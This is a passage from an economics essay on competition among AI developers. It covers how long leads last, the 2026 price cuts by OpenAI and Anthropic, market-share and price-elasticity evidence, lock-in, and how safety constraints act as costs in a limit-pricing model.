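### Who has more reason to invest

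Even without learning from sales, a leader may invest more because it has more to lose. Suppose the two firms in the running example, with costs of 20 and 30, compete for a discovery that only one of them can have and that would cut its cost to 10. If the leader wins, it keeps charging 30 and earns 1,400 per period. If the rival wins, the rival earns 800 and the leader earns nothing. The leader would therefore pay up to 1,400 per period for the discovery, and the rival only 800.

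Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), a survey of the research that followed, Gilbert wrote that the result requires, among other things, that the firm that spends the most be almost certain to win and that rivals have no other way into the market. Neither is true of AI, where research is uncertain and several developers can arrive at similar ideas. Salant added in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) that newcomers that are better at research always win the race if the winner can sell the patent.

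The comparison reverses if the leader does not expect the rival to make the discovery. The leader then gains only 700 from investing, since it already earns 700, while the rival would still gain 800. Kenneth Arrow identified this effect in 1962. A firm with a profitable product gains less from a better one because the new product partly replaces sales of the old. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when discovery depends on chance and the new technology makes the old one obsolete, the established firm invests less than its challenger.

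How long a lead lasts also depends on how hard firms compete on price. Gilbert describes work by Jan Boone in which the most efficient firm values a new technology most when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm values it most when competition is weak. Differences between AI models weaken price competition and keep prices above cost, so they may also give followers more reason to catch up.

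A leader might not need to invest more than its rival if the rival gives up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) discusses earlier models with no uncertainty, in which even a tiny advantage lets the leader shut its rival out of the race. The rival knows the leader could always outpace it, so it does not compete, and the leader can proceed as slowly as it likes.

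Uncertainty makes it harder to discourage a rival in this way. Gilbert reports simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which firms accumulate knowledge that makes a discovery more likely. A leader with a lot of knowledge can reduce its effort, and the follower may work harder to catch up. If each addition to a firm's knowledge is worth less than the one before, the follower always spends more than the leader.

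AI developers do not seem to have relaxed or given up. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, to $50 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Meta was spending heavily to catch up. This does not fit very well with either the models in which a small lead discourages rivals or those in which the leader relaxes.

### AI that speeds up AI research

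The theories so far treat the product and the research as separate. But AI can help develop the next model, so a developer with a better model may also be faster at research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. They argue that it could let one developer pull further ahead until it dominates the market, as long as progress does not become too much harder. When they wrote in late 2024, AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. It now writes most of the code at the leading developers.

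In the simple rule, such a feedback loop would make the growth rate depend on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader still needs to spend 350 to add 1 to a lead of 10, but at a lead of 20 its better AI halves this to 175. The growth rate is then 2% per unit of lead. If imitation erodes 30% of the lead between releases, the lead grows when it is above 15 and shrinks when it is below.

| Releases from now | Starting lead of 14 | Starting lead of 16 |
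| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 47.3 |

With a feedback loop, two developers in nearly the same position can end up far apart. The loop also makes it hard to predict from past experience whether a lead will last, because even if every lead so far has disappeared, a larger one might last.

When a developer sells its best model, competitors can use it for their own research, such as writing code and planning experiments, which weakens the feedback loop. Keeping the model for internal use preserves the advantage but gives up the sales revenue. thomaaaskirk expects Anthropic to do this and thinks it could make AI more of a winner-takes-all market. As a policy response, Korinek and Vipra suggest ensuring that outsiders quickly gain access to the leading companies' most capable tools.

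Withholding a model is more attractive when chips are scarce, because the developer can use them for research instead of serving customers. The developer might then look weaker to customers while its lead is growing.

### How followers catch up

Using published research is the cheapest way to catch up. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to bet on large language models and took the lead with them. Korinek and Vipra report that most AI labs shared their findings about model design quite freely until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and that competition then ended the practice.

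Ideas also spread when researchers change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta offered leading researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. But Korinek and Vipra note that researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power, and that new companies have to pay them extra to move. Staff movement can therefore favour the richest companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in connection with a $650 million licensing deal.

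Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. The follower sends the model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. thomaaaskirk argues that this achieves similar performance for a fraction of the cost and lets the follower undercut the leader's price.

Distillation has limits as a way to overtake a leader. The follower cannot start until it has access to the leader's model, so it cannot copy one that the leader keeps private. By the time the follower has collected the model's answers and trained its own, the leader may have a better model. The leader can also slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, though hiding the reasoning makes the product less useful to some customers.

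Open-weight models spread a capability furthest, because other developers can build on them directly. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen series on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Xu and colleagues. But a company can stop publishing its weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark when it introduced that model in April 2026.

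### The evidence on growth and erosion

Leads among the top developers have so far tended to disappear quickly. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The best models were so close that users comparing two answers would prefer OpenAI's to Google's only about 55% of the time.

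Anthropic's record also counts against the idea that the developer with the most money must extend its lead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Yet in December 2026 it sells one of the three strongest public models. If OpenAI's extra spending had enlarged its lead faster than competitors could erode it, Anthropic should have fallen further behind.

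The gap in resources between these companies and everyone else is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world as a whole. If the two companies started with a combined 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. The estimates are tentative, and the growth may well slow before then.

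Korinek and Vipra expected competition to remain fierce for a while but saw several reasons why one or a few firms might later dominate the market. Rising development costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, and customers tend to stay with what they know. On the other hand, unlike users of a social network, AI users gain little directly from a service having many other users. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether development costs or expected profits would grow faster.

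The most direct measure of how long a lead lasts is how far followers lag behind. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. OpenAI would have needed ten months to recover its spending on GPT-5. If that lag is typical, a developer in OpenAI's position would face competition from an equally good free model before it recovered its costs. It would have to earn the money faster or keep customers who had no need to switch.

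The value of a lag also depends on how quickly the technology improves. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months between 2023 and 2024, which is more than a fourfold reduction per year. AI chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so most of the reduction probably came from better algorithms and software and from thinner profit margins.

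At that rate, if the leader's cost is 20, a rival six months behind has a cost of about 43. The leader can charge 43 and earn about 1,300 in the running example. If costs fell by only a third each year, the rival's cost would be about 24.5, and the leader would earn about 340. Faster progress therefore makes a short lead more valuable, even though it makes each model obsolete sooner. thomaaaskirk likewise argues that slower progress would put today's leading developers in trouble, because cheaper competitors would catch up.

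Imitation and rival investment seem to have reduced leads among the top developers faster than reinvested profit has enlarged them. But this evidence comes from released models, and the effects of AI-assisted research would show up first in models that developers use internally. If a leader released only what it needed to stay slightly ahead, its competitors could appear to be six months behind when the real gap was much longer.

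## What prices and market shares in 2025 and 2026 show

The basic limit-pricing model makes three predictions about prices and sales:

1. The leader's price follows the rival's cost, not the leader's own.
2. A rival with higher costs, after adjusting for quality, sells almost nothing.
3. A small gap in price moves a large share of the sales.

These predictions depend on how similar the products are. In the running example with close but imperfect substitutes (γ = 0.9), the leader charges about 30.1. Its price drops to 23.8 if its own cost falls by 10, but only to 27.3 if the rival's cost falls by the same amount. The rival makes 26% of the sales, and a 1% price cut by the leader raises the leader's sales by only about 3%. So if AI models differ even slightly, all three predictions could fail even when developers compete hard on price.

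Developers do not publish their marginal costs, so nobody outside the companies can test the first prediction directly. The size and timing of price changes, and the companies' explanations for them, give some indirect evidence.

### The price cuts of 2026

Developers of closed models (those whose parameters they keep private) rarely changed their prices in 2025. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to hundreds of models through one connection. In a given week, a seller had a 1.8% chance of changing its price for a closed model and a 5.5% chance for an open-weight one. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price. Buyers gained mainly because new models were better. The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what one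 had cost two years before.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to cut prices every few weeks. The table gives prices per million tokens. Where a new model replaced an old one, the first price is the old model's. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical coding job with 10 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 100,000 of output.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
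| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.08 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 → $0.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 | $6 → $1.20 | $1.80 → $0.36 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.40 | $30 → $20 | $9.00 → $6.80 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $0.02 → $0.01 | $1.20 → $0.50 | $0.36 → $0.17 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $0.40 → $0.20 | $20 → $10 | $6.80 → $3.40 |
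| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.20 | $25 → $20 | $8.50 → $4.80 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.20 → $0.10 | $10 | $3.40 → $2.40 |

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the July prices, and OpenAI's price list confirms those of August and 22 September. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* confirms that model's prices. The figures for DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol come from a timeline by the programmer Max Woolf. His *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) also lists some smaller changes. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, then made that price permanent in August.

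Cached input matters because a coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step. Woolf estimates that cached input accounts for 96% to 99% of what users spend on tokens for such agents, a much larger share than in the example job. Anthropic cut the main rates for Opus by only 20%, but the example job became 44% cheaper. Anthropic estimates a saving of about 40% for typical work. Between the launches of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and GPT-6.1 Sol in September, the cost of the example job on OpenAI's mid-priced model fell by 73%.

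### Competition, lower costs or promotion

OpenAI attributed its 80% cut to Luna's price to greater efficiency. It reported that one group of improvements had reduced the cost of serving its model by 20% and another had made token generation over 15% more efficient. If both apply to Luna and their effects multiply, its cost per token fell by about 30%. Then either Luna's original price was at least 3.5 times its serving cost at the time, or OpenAI now sells it at a loss. OpenAI also credits years of earlier work, but it had launched the GPT-5.6 models only three weeks before the cut, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), so it could have taken that work into account when it set the launch price.

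Competition explains the size of the cut better. In eight days in July, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released strong models at lower prices than the leading American ones, according to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Woolf points to an OpenAI chart of quality and cost per task, on which Luna at its old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. OpenAI cut the price of its middle model, Terra, by only 20% that day and did not change Sol's. This fits limit pricing, in which a better or cheaper rival forces down the price of whatever it can replace.

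OpenAI didn't have to match DeepSeek's price per token. Even after the cut, the example job cost more than four times as much with Luna as with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A developer can charge more per token if its model needs fewer tokens or succeeds more often, as with the quality-adjusted limit price.

In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens from $30 to $20 per million. Four weeks earlier, in July, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 at $25 per million output tokens. Opus 5 had nearly the performance of Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5, at half the price per token. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes the release as a response to Sol and Chinese competitors.

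Opus 5.5 needs less computing than Opus 5, and Anthropic gave the lower serving cost as its reason for charging less. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also raised customers' usage limits. This makes its explanation more believable, because offering more use of a model that was no cheaper to run would be expensive during a computing shortage.

If Anthropic did pass on its own savings, that would count against the basic limit-pricing model, in which the leader keeps them. It would fit the version with imperfect substitutes, in which the leader passes on 63% of a fall in its own cost. But the effects of lower costs and competition on prices are hard to separate when every developer is becoming more efficient. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol within hours of Opus 5.5 and also said it was passing on savings. If both companies' costs fell for similar reasons, competition would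 have forced each to cut its price even if it preferred to keep the savings.

The companies may also have wanted to attract customers before going public. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported in October that both needed to show investors they had sustainable businesses. That gives them reasons to raise or cut prices, since a cut helps growth but reduces profit margins. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for both developers to profit from AI.

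Only the August cut to Sol was openly promotional. *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, said the lower price would last until at least 21 November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half that price a month later, so the end of the promotion would be weak evidence of whether OpenAI could have returned to the old price.

Profit margins on individual models would help distinguish these explanations. If a developer cut a model's price because serving costs fell, its margin on that model should stay about the same. If it cut the price because of competition, the margin should shrink, and cuts should be largest where a rival's model is the closest substitute. A promotion should end with a price rise, or at least favour new customers over existing ones.

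Company accounts combine all models, so they can't yet isolate the effect of lower prices. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell in the third quarter, but Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of that quarter. The fourth-quarter figures will be more informative, though the high cost of short-term computing may still obscure the effect.

### Why the best models stayed expensive

OpenAI launched its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of GPT-6 Sol and a hundred times that of GPT-6 Luna. By December, Astra's successor cost $8 and $40, still four times as much as the corresponding Sol model.

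A capability premium could explain the price gap, since some buyers value a better model far more than others do. Larger models also cost more to serve, so part of the gap probably reflects that cost.

Serving costs probably don't fully explain the prices of the two leading developers' best models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 two days before OpenAI launched Astra at the same rates, and the prices of their successors also match. The companies use different chips and designs, so their costs are unlikely to be identical, and each probably considers the other's price when setting its own. Identical prices are not evidence of fierce price competition, though, because a firm trying to take its rival's customers would charge less. The developers do compete on the price of cached input, for which Fable 5.1 cost a quarter as much as Astra.

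The premium depends on how well cheaper models do the same work. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work at 40% of its price per token. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra at a fifth of the price. If these comparisons are right, buyers pay the premium for a fairly small set of hard tasks, or because they cannot tell in advance which tasks need the better model.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a similar split over a longer period. Between 2020 and early 2026, the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.5 years, while flagship prices followed no clear trend. However, Du counts a model as a flagship only if its input price is above $5 per million tokens, a definition GPT-5.6 Sol never met. A top model whose price fell to $5 or less would move into another group, so the flagship trend leaves out some price cuts.

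### Market shares and concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal sellers score 2,500. Du reports that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly equivalent to going from two equal sellers to five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%.

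These figures are not reliable enough to use as measurements. Du had no sales data and estimated the shares from unspecified proxies. The paper's three datasets cover only list prices, training costs and notable price changes. OpenAI's estimated 65% share contributes 4,225 of the index's original 4,558 points, so if its true share in 2023 was 55%, the index would have started much lower. The fall in concentration is believable, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023, but the estimate that it fell by "about half" could be quite wrong.

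Du also says the market has become only moderately concentrated, but this relies on an old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. The American competition authorities lowered the threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so a market with an index of 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated.

OpenRouter provides data on actual usage, though for a small and unusual part of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that the largest developer there had between 25% and 50% of the tokens at any time in 2025, and the second largest had 15% to 30%, but the leader kept changing. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a fast coding model in August. The ten most popular models in December had about 30% of the market in September, and none of them existed in February.

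Open-weight models then gained ground rapidly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four developers, trillion tokens | Their share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
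| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, use of the four developers' closed models nearly tripled, while use of all other models grew about 16-fold. The four developers' share therefore fell sharply, even if few of their customers left.

A developer could lose most of the token traffic and still keep most of the revenue if its prices are much higher than its rivals'. Taboga cites average prices from mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those averages, 23% of the tokens, sold at the closed price, would bring in about 71% of the revenue. This calculation is rough because it treats all other models as open and prices have changed since.

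OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and about half of the use is programming. They have chosen a service designed to make switching between models easy. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and businesses that buy straight from the developer. Woolf describes OpenRouter as the place to go for open-weight models, so some of the shift in 2026 may reflect new customers who came for those models.

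Estimates of open models' market share differ even among researchers using the same marketplace. Demirer and colleagues find that the share rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Taboga cites an estimate of only about 20% from May to September.

Concentration is much higher within particular uses. Demirer and colleagues calculated a concentration index of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation. In a market with two sellers, an index of 8,000 would mean that one had 89% of sales. Some parts of the AI market may therefore be close to winner-takes-most, even though several developers do well overall.

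### How strongly buyers respond to price

Open-weight models allow an unusually clean test of the prediction that small price differences shift large shares of the market, because several hosts sell access to the same model and their products are nearly identical. In the basic economic model, the cheapest host would get all the customers.

Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of prices and sales to compare hosts of the same model on the same day. Allowing for lasting differences between hosts, they estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means a host that cut its price by 10% sold about 12% more tokens. Prices for the same model also varied widely between hosts, which could not happen if every buyer chose the cheapest.

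The long-run response to price is probably larger than the estimated elasticity of −1.11. At that elasticity, a host would maximize its profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost, which seems implausible for competing hosts. The estimate measures reactions to short-run price changes, and some customers will take longer to notice them or change their settings. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and a cheap one may run out of computing capacity. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, so the estimate partly reflects its rules rather than buyers' decisions.

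The gap between open and closed models is harder to attribute to slow reactions. In a comparison of 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that an open model cost 87% less than a closed one with the same score on a composite of AI tests. Yet closed models had over half of OpenRouter's traffic throughout 2025. The test scores may miss qualities that buyers care about, or buyers may worry about privacy, support and reputation. Whichever kind of model was better value, at least a quarter of the traffic went to the other.

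*State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that overall demand responds weakly to price. Businesses pay for expensive models for important tasks, while hobbyists and people running automated systems look for cheap ones. Many open models that cost almost nothing still have few users because they are unreliable or suit no particular job.

GPT-6 Sol shows the limits of a low price. It cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5, which came out the same day, but Woolf considers its performance disappointing, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

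Investors also seem to think some models are much closer substitutes than others. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell 35% and 17%. Contracts that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5.0% and 1.8%, according to Taboga. Kimi K3 was near the frontier, and a standard set of tests cost 29% less to run on it than on GPT-5.6 Sol. If customers cared only about performance and price, Kimi K3 should have threatened the American developers at least as much as the Chinese ones. The comparison is rough, because the contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and other news moved markets that week, including renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

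Serving capacity limited the threat as well. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it could not meet the demand.

### Switching and using several suppliers

Buyers adopt new models quickly, but often from a developer they already use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of the main competing models hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any obvious loss to the popular models Fradkin compared it with, so it seems to have attracted new uses.

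Claude 3.7 Sonnet was used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin suggests several possible reasons, including brand, better integration with coding tools and qualities that tests don't measure.

These studies compare what happened before and after each release, so a coincidence, such as a large app joining OpenRouter in the same week, could distort their results. But the pattern recurred when Demirer and colleagues extended the work and found that Claude 4 Sonnet also took most of its use from its predecessor. Loyalty still had limits, as xAI's coding model later displaced Claude as programmers' most popular choice on OpenRouter.

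Apps commonly use more than one model. Fradkin examined four popular apps, two for coding and two for chat, and found that all four used models from more than one developer. If each model is best at something, several developers can sell to the same customer.

Data on individual firms give a different impression. Demirer and colleagues studied customers of Microsoft's cloud service and found that the share using two or more models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But one model accounted for over 90% of use at most of these firms, so they may have only been experimenting with the others. Microsoft sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time, so the figures are weak evidence of how many firms used competing developers. The data also predate the rise of coding agents and the price cuts of 2026.

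A firm that sends 5% of its work to a second developer can still benefit from competition. It has already approved the supplier and connected its software, so it could move the other 95% quickly if prices diverged. Market shares can therefore look stable while the threat of switching keeps prices down.

### Lock-in as an escape from price competition

Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to a model is a very poor business in the long run. Several developers have similar models and costs, and customers can switch easily, so competition should push the price of tokens towards marginal cost. They calculate that at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion to recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment within five years.

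But they expect developers to escape by selling products that customers find hard to leave. An AI system that works inside a company for a year accumulates documents, instructions and knowledge of how the company operates. Employees get used to it and may forget how to do the work without it. Developers can add long contracts, or bundle AI with other software as Microsoft and Google do. Customers may also find it hard to judge the quality of an AI system's advice, in which case they will tend to stay with a supplier they trust.

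In the running example, suppose both firms have a cost of 30 per unit and the leader's customers would have to spend 10 per unit to switch. The leader can charge 40, sell 60 units and earn 600, although its product is no better than the rival's and no cheaper to make. Without the switching cost, it would earn nothing.

The developer may not keep that profit. If firms know that each captured market will later be worth 600, they will offer discounts of up to 600 to capture it, as they did when sales reduced future costs. Lock-in is most profitable for a developer that already has customers its rivals did not compete for.

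The evidence on whether lock-in protects developers is mixed. Woolf thinks they have little protection because programmers can switch models easily. Taboga sees the need to move chat histories, access permissions and connections to other software as a real obstacle to switching, but also reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Lindy's saving was unusually large, though. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier that accepts legal responsibility for their data, and a downloaded model does not come with one.

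Customers can also anticipate lock-in. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that large companies will demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and that shared technical standards could make AI agents easy to replace. Much of the valuable data is already stored in other firms' software. Big Technology points out that developers that sell finished products also face a wider range of competitors, including established software companies with better access to customers.

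The usage data cannot settle this argument because they come mostly from metered access, where lock-in is weakest. Most of Anthropic's customers in the first half of 2026 bought metered access, and many could leave at short notice. If developers succeed in selling multi-year contracts and company-wide AI agents, market shares should become more stable and prices should respond more slowly to new competitors.

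### How the predictions fared

The prediction that the leader's price follows the rival's cost is partly right. It fits best for cheap models, where open-weight competitors are close, and Luna's 80% price cut is the strongest evidence for it. It fits Opus 5.5 less well, if Anthropic's explanation is true, and is of little use for the most capable models, which no cheap rival can fully replace. Rivals' prices and developers' own costs both matter at every level.

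The prediction that a rival offering worse value sells almost nothing is wrong for the market as a whole. Open and closed models have both sold in large quantities despite an enormous price gap, and the leading developer on OpenRouter never had much more than half of usage. The prediction may be nearly right for some jobs, such as translation, so a developer could sell almost nothing for one job while doing well in others.

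The evidence least supports the prediction that small price gaps move large shares. Even between hosts of the same model, a 10% price cut raised sales by only about 12% in the short run. Large gaps can move large shares, as when open-weight models gained most of OpenRouter's traffic within six months. A developer that charges slightly more than its rivals probably has time to respond before it loses many customers, but one that charges several times as much for similar work may not.

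## A safety constraint as a cost in the model

Safety constraints can affect different parts of the limit-pricing model, so two constraints that sound equally strict can differ a lot in how much they cost and who pays.

### Six forms of constraint

The last column of the table gives the size of constraint that would halve the leader's profit in the running example, from 700 to 350.

| Form | Example | Term it changes | Size that costs the leader 350 |
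| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra computing per request | Software that checks every answer | Marginal cost | 5 per unit |
| Less useful product | Refusals, withheld abilities | Capability lead | Buyers would pay 5 less |
| Later release | Extra months of testing | Tenure | Half the tenure |
| Added fixed cost | Safety research | Development cost, F | 350 |
| Refused customers | Turning away a risky industry | Sales | Half the customers |
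| Cap on training | A limit on computing per training run | Future capability lead | Next lead is 5 instead of 10 |

Only extra computing raises the cost of each unit, so it counts as a safety cost, s. A less useful product has the same effect on profit if every buyer dislikes the change equally. If buyers would pay 5 less for the leader's model than for the rival's, the limit price falls from 30 to 25, and the leader earns 5 on each of its 70 units.

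Most refusals matter to only a few buyers. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that increasingly restrictive models hold back security teams responding to an incident. For those teams, the restriction may be almost as bad as having no access, while a novelist using the same model would probably not notice it.

Refusing customers can help the rival more than it hurts the leader. If the leader turns away 10% of its buyers, it loses 70 in profit. If the rival can price those buyers separately, it can charge them its monopoly price of 65. It then sells 3.5 units and raises its profit from zero to 122.50.

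An added fixed cost changes neither the price nor who makes the sales today, but it makes the next model harder to pay for. It also raises average cost more for a small developer. In the example with close but imperfect substitutes, the leader sells 53 units and the rival 19. Safety research costing 190 adds about 3.60 to the leader's average cost and 10 to the rival's.

A developer can take the computing for safety work from customers, which reduces its sales, or from capability research, which delays its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in a model of one developer that starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Taking the computing from capability research is better if customers could not use much of what becomes free once that research is finished, or if capability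 research already takes more than about 64% of the total. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that this developer should take the computing from capability research.

### Who pays for a safety cost

Suppose that safety measures add 5 to the cost of each unit. If only the leader bears this cost, its marginal cost rises from 20 to 25. The price stays at 30 because the rival's cost still sets it, so buyers pay nothing towards the safety measures. The leader sells the same 70 units, and its profit falls from 700 to 350.

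If only the rival bears the cost, the price rises to 35. The leader sells 65 units and earns 975. Buyers pay more but get no extra safety, because the rival sells nothing and so spends nothing on its safety measures.

If both firms bear the safety cost, the price is again 35, but the leader's unit cost is 25 and it earns 650. The leader recovers all of the 325 it spends on safety through the higher price, and its profit falls by 50 only because it sells five fewer units. Buyers lose 337.50, counting the purchases they give up, which is 87% of the combined loss to buyers and the leader.

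The table adds the results for close substitutes (γ = 0.9), where the rival also makes sales.

| Who bears the cost of 5 | Price, identical products | Leader's profit, identical products | Leader's profit, close substitutes | Rival's profit, close substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 30 | 700 | 536 | 66 |
| Leader alone | 30 | 350 | 356 | 129 |
| Rival alone | 35 | 975 | 697 | 15 |
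| Both | 35 | 650 | 489 | 50 |

When the products differ slightly, a leader that bears the cost alone can pass on some of it by raising its price by about 3.10, so its profit falls by a third instead of a half. A rival that bears the cost alone loses more than three quarters of its profit, and it would lose its last customer at a safety cost of about 9.5. If the leader also bears the cost, the rival loses only a quarter of its profit.

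With identical products, a constrained leader gains 300 if its rival has to accept the same constraint, so it has a selfish reason to ask for common rules, whatever its other reasons. It would gain even more from a rule that bound only the rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The example gives some support to that worry, but it also shows that the leader earns 50 less under a common rule than it would if neither firm were constrained.

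### How much safety a leader can afford

If only the leader bears the safety cost s, it keeps the market as long as s is less than its cost lead, which is 10 in the example. If s were 12, the leader's marginal cost would be 32, and the rival would charge 32, sell 68 units and earn 136.

Repaying the cost of training is harder. The recovery condition becomes

(c₂ − c₁ − s) × Q(c₂) ≥ F

which gives an upper limit on the safety cost:

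s ≤ (c₂ − c₁) − F ÷ Q(c₂)

In the example, (10 − s) × 70 must be at least the training cost. If training costs 700, the leader can spend nothing on safety. If it costs 350, the leader can afford a safety cost of up to 5. The last column of the table gives the limit if the rival bears the same safety cost, which raises the price.

| Training cost | Highest safety cost, leader alone | Highest safety cost, both firms |
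| --- | --- | --- |
| 175 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 350 | 5 | 35 |
| 525 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 |

At a training cost of 350, the leader can afford seven times as much safety if its rival has to pay for it too. Buyers cover the expense through higher prices, and a safety cost of 35 would halve the number of units they buy. Constraining both firms doesn't help a leader that was only just breaking even, because any price increase reduces its sales.

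A leader can also have enough of a lead to keep its customers but not enough to repay its training. Suppose training cost 350 and the safety cost is 7. The leader still makes every sale and earns 210 above its running costs, so it keeps its model on the market, but it has no reason to train another on the same terms. Its market share would not show that it was about to stop being a frontier developer.

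A capability lead lets the developer afford a higher per-unit safety cost. If buyers would pay 10 more for the leader's model, it can afford a safety cost of 10 per unit even when training cost 700. Fixed safety costs reduce the amount it can afford. Gan cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If a leader that had spent 350 on capability research added enough safety research to reach that share, its fixed cost would rise to 525, and the safety cost it could afford on each unit would fall from 5 to 2.5.

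### Delay and caps on training

A delay shortens the time a developer has to earn back its training cost. If the model would have been its leading product for T months, the developer releases it D months late, and it earns m a month above serving costs, the condition is

m × (T − D) ≥ F

It can delay by at most T − F ÷ m and still recover its training cost. Suppose the leader in the running example earns its 700 over ten months, or 70 a month. If training cost 350, the leader needs five months to recover it and can delay by at most five. A safety cost of 2 on each unit would reduce its earnings to 56 a month, so it would need 6.25 months and could delay by at most 3.75.

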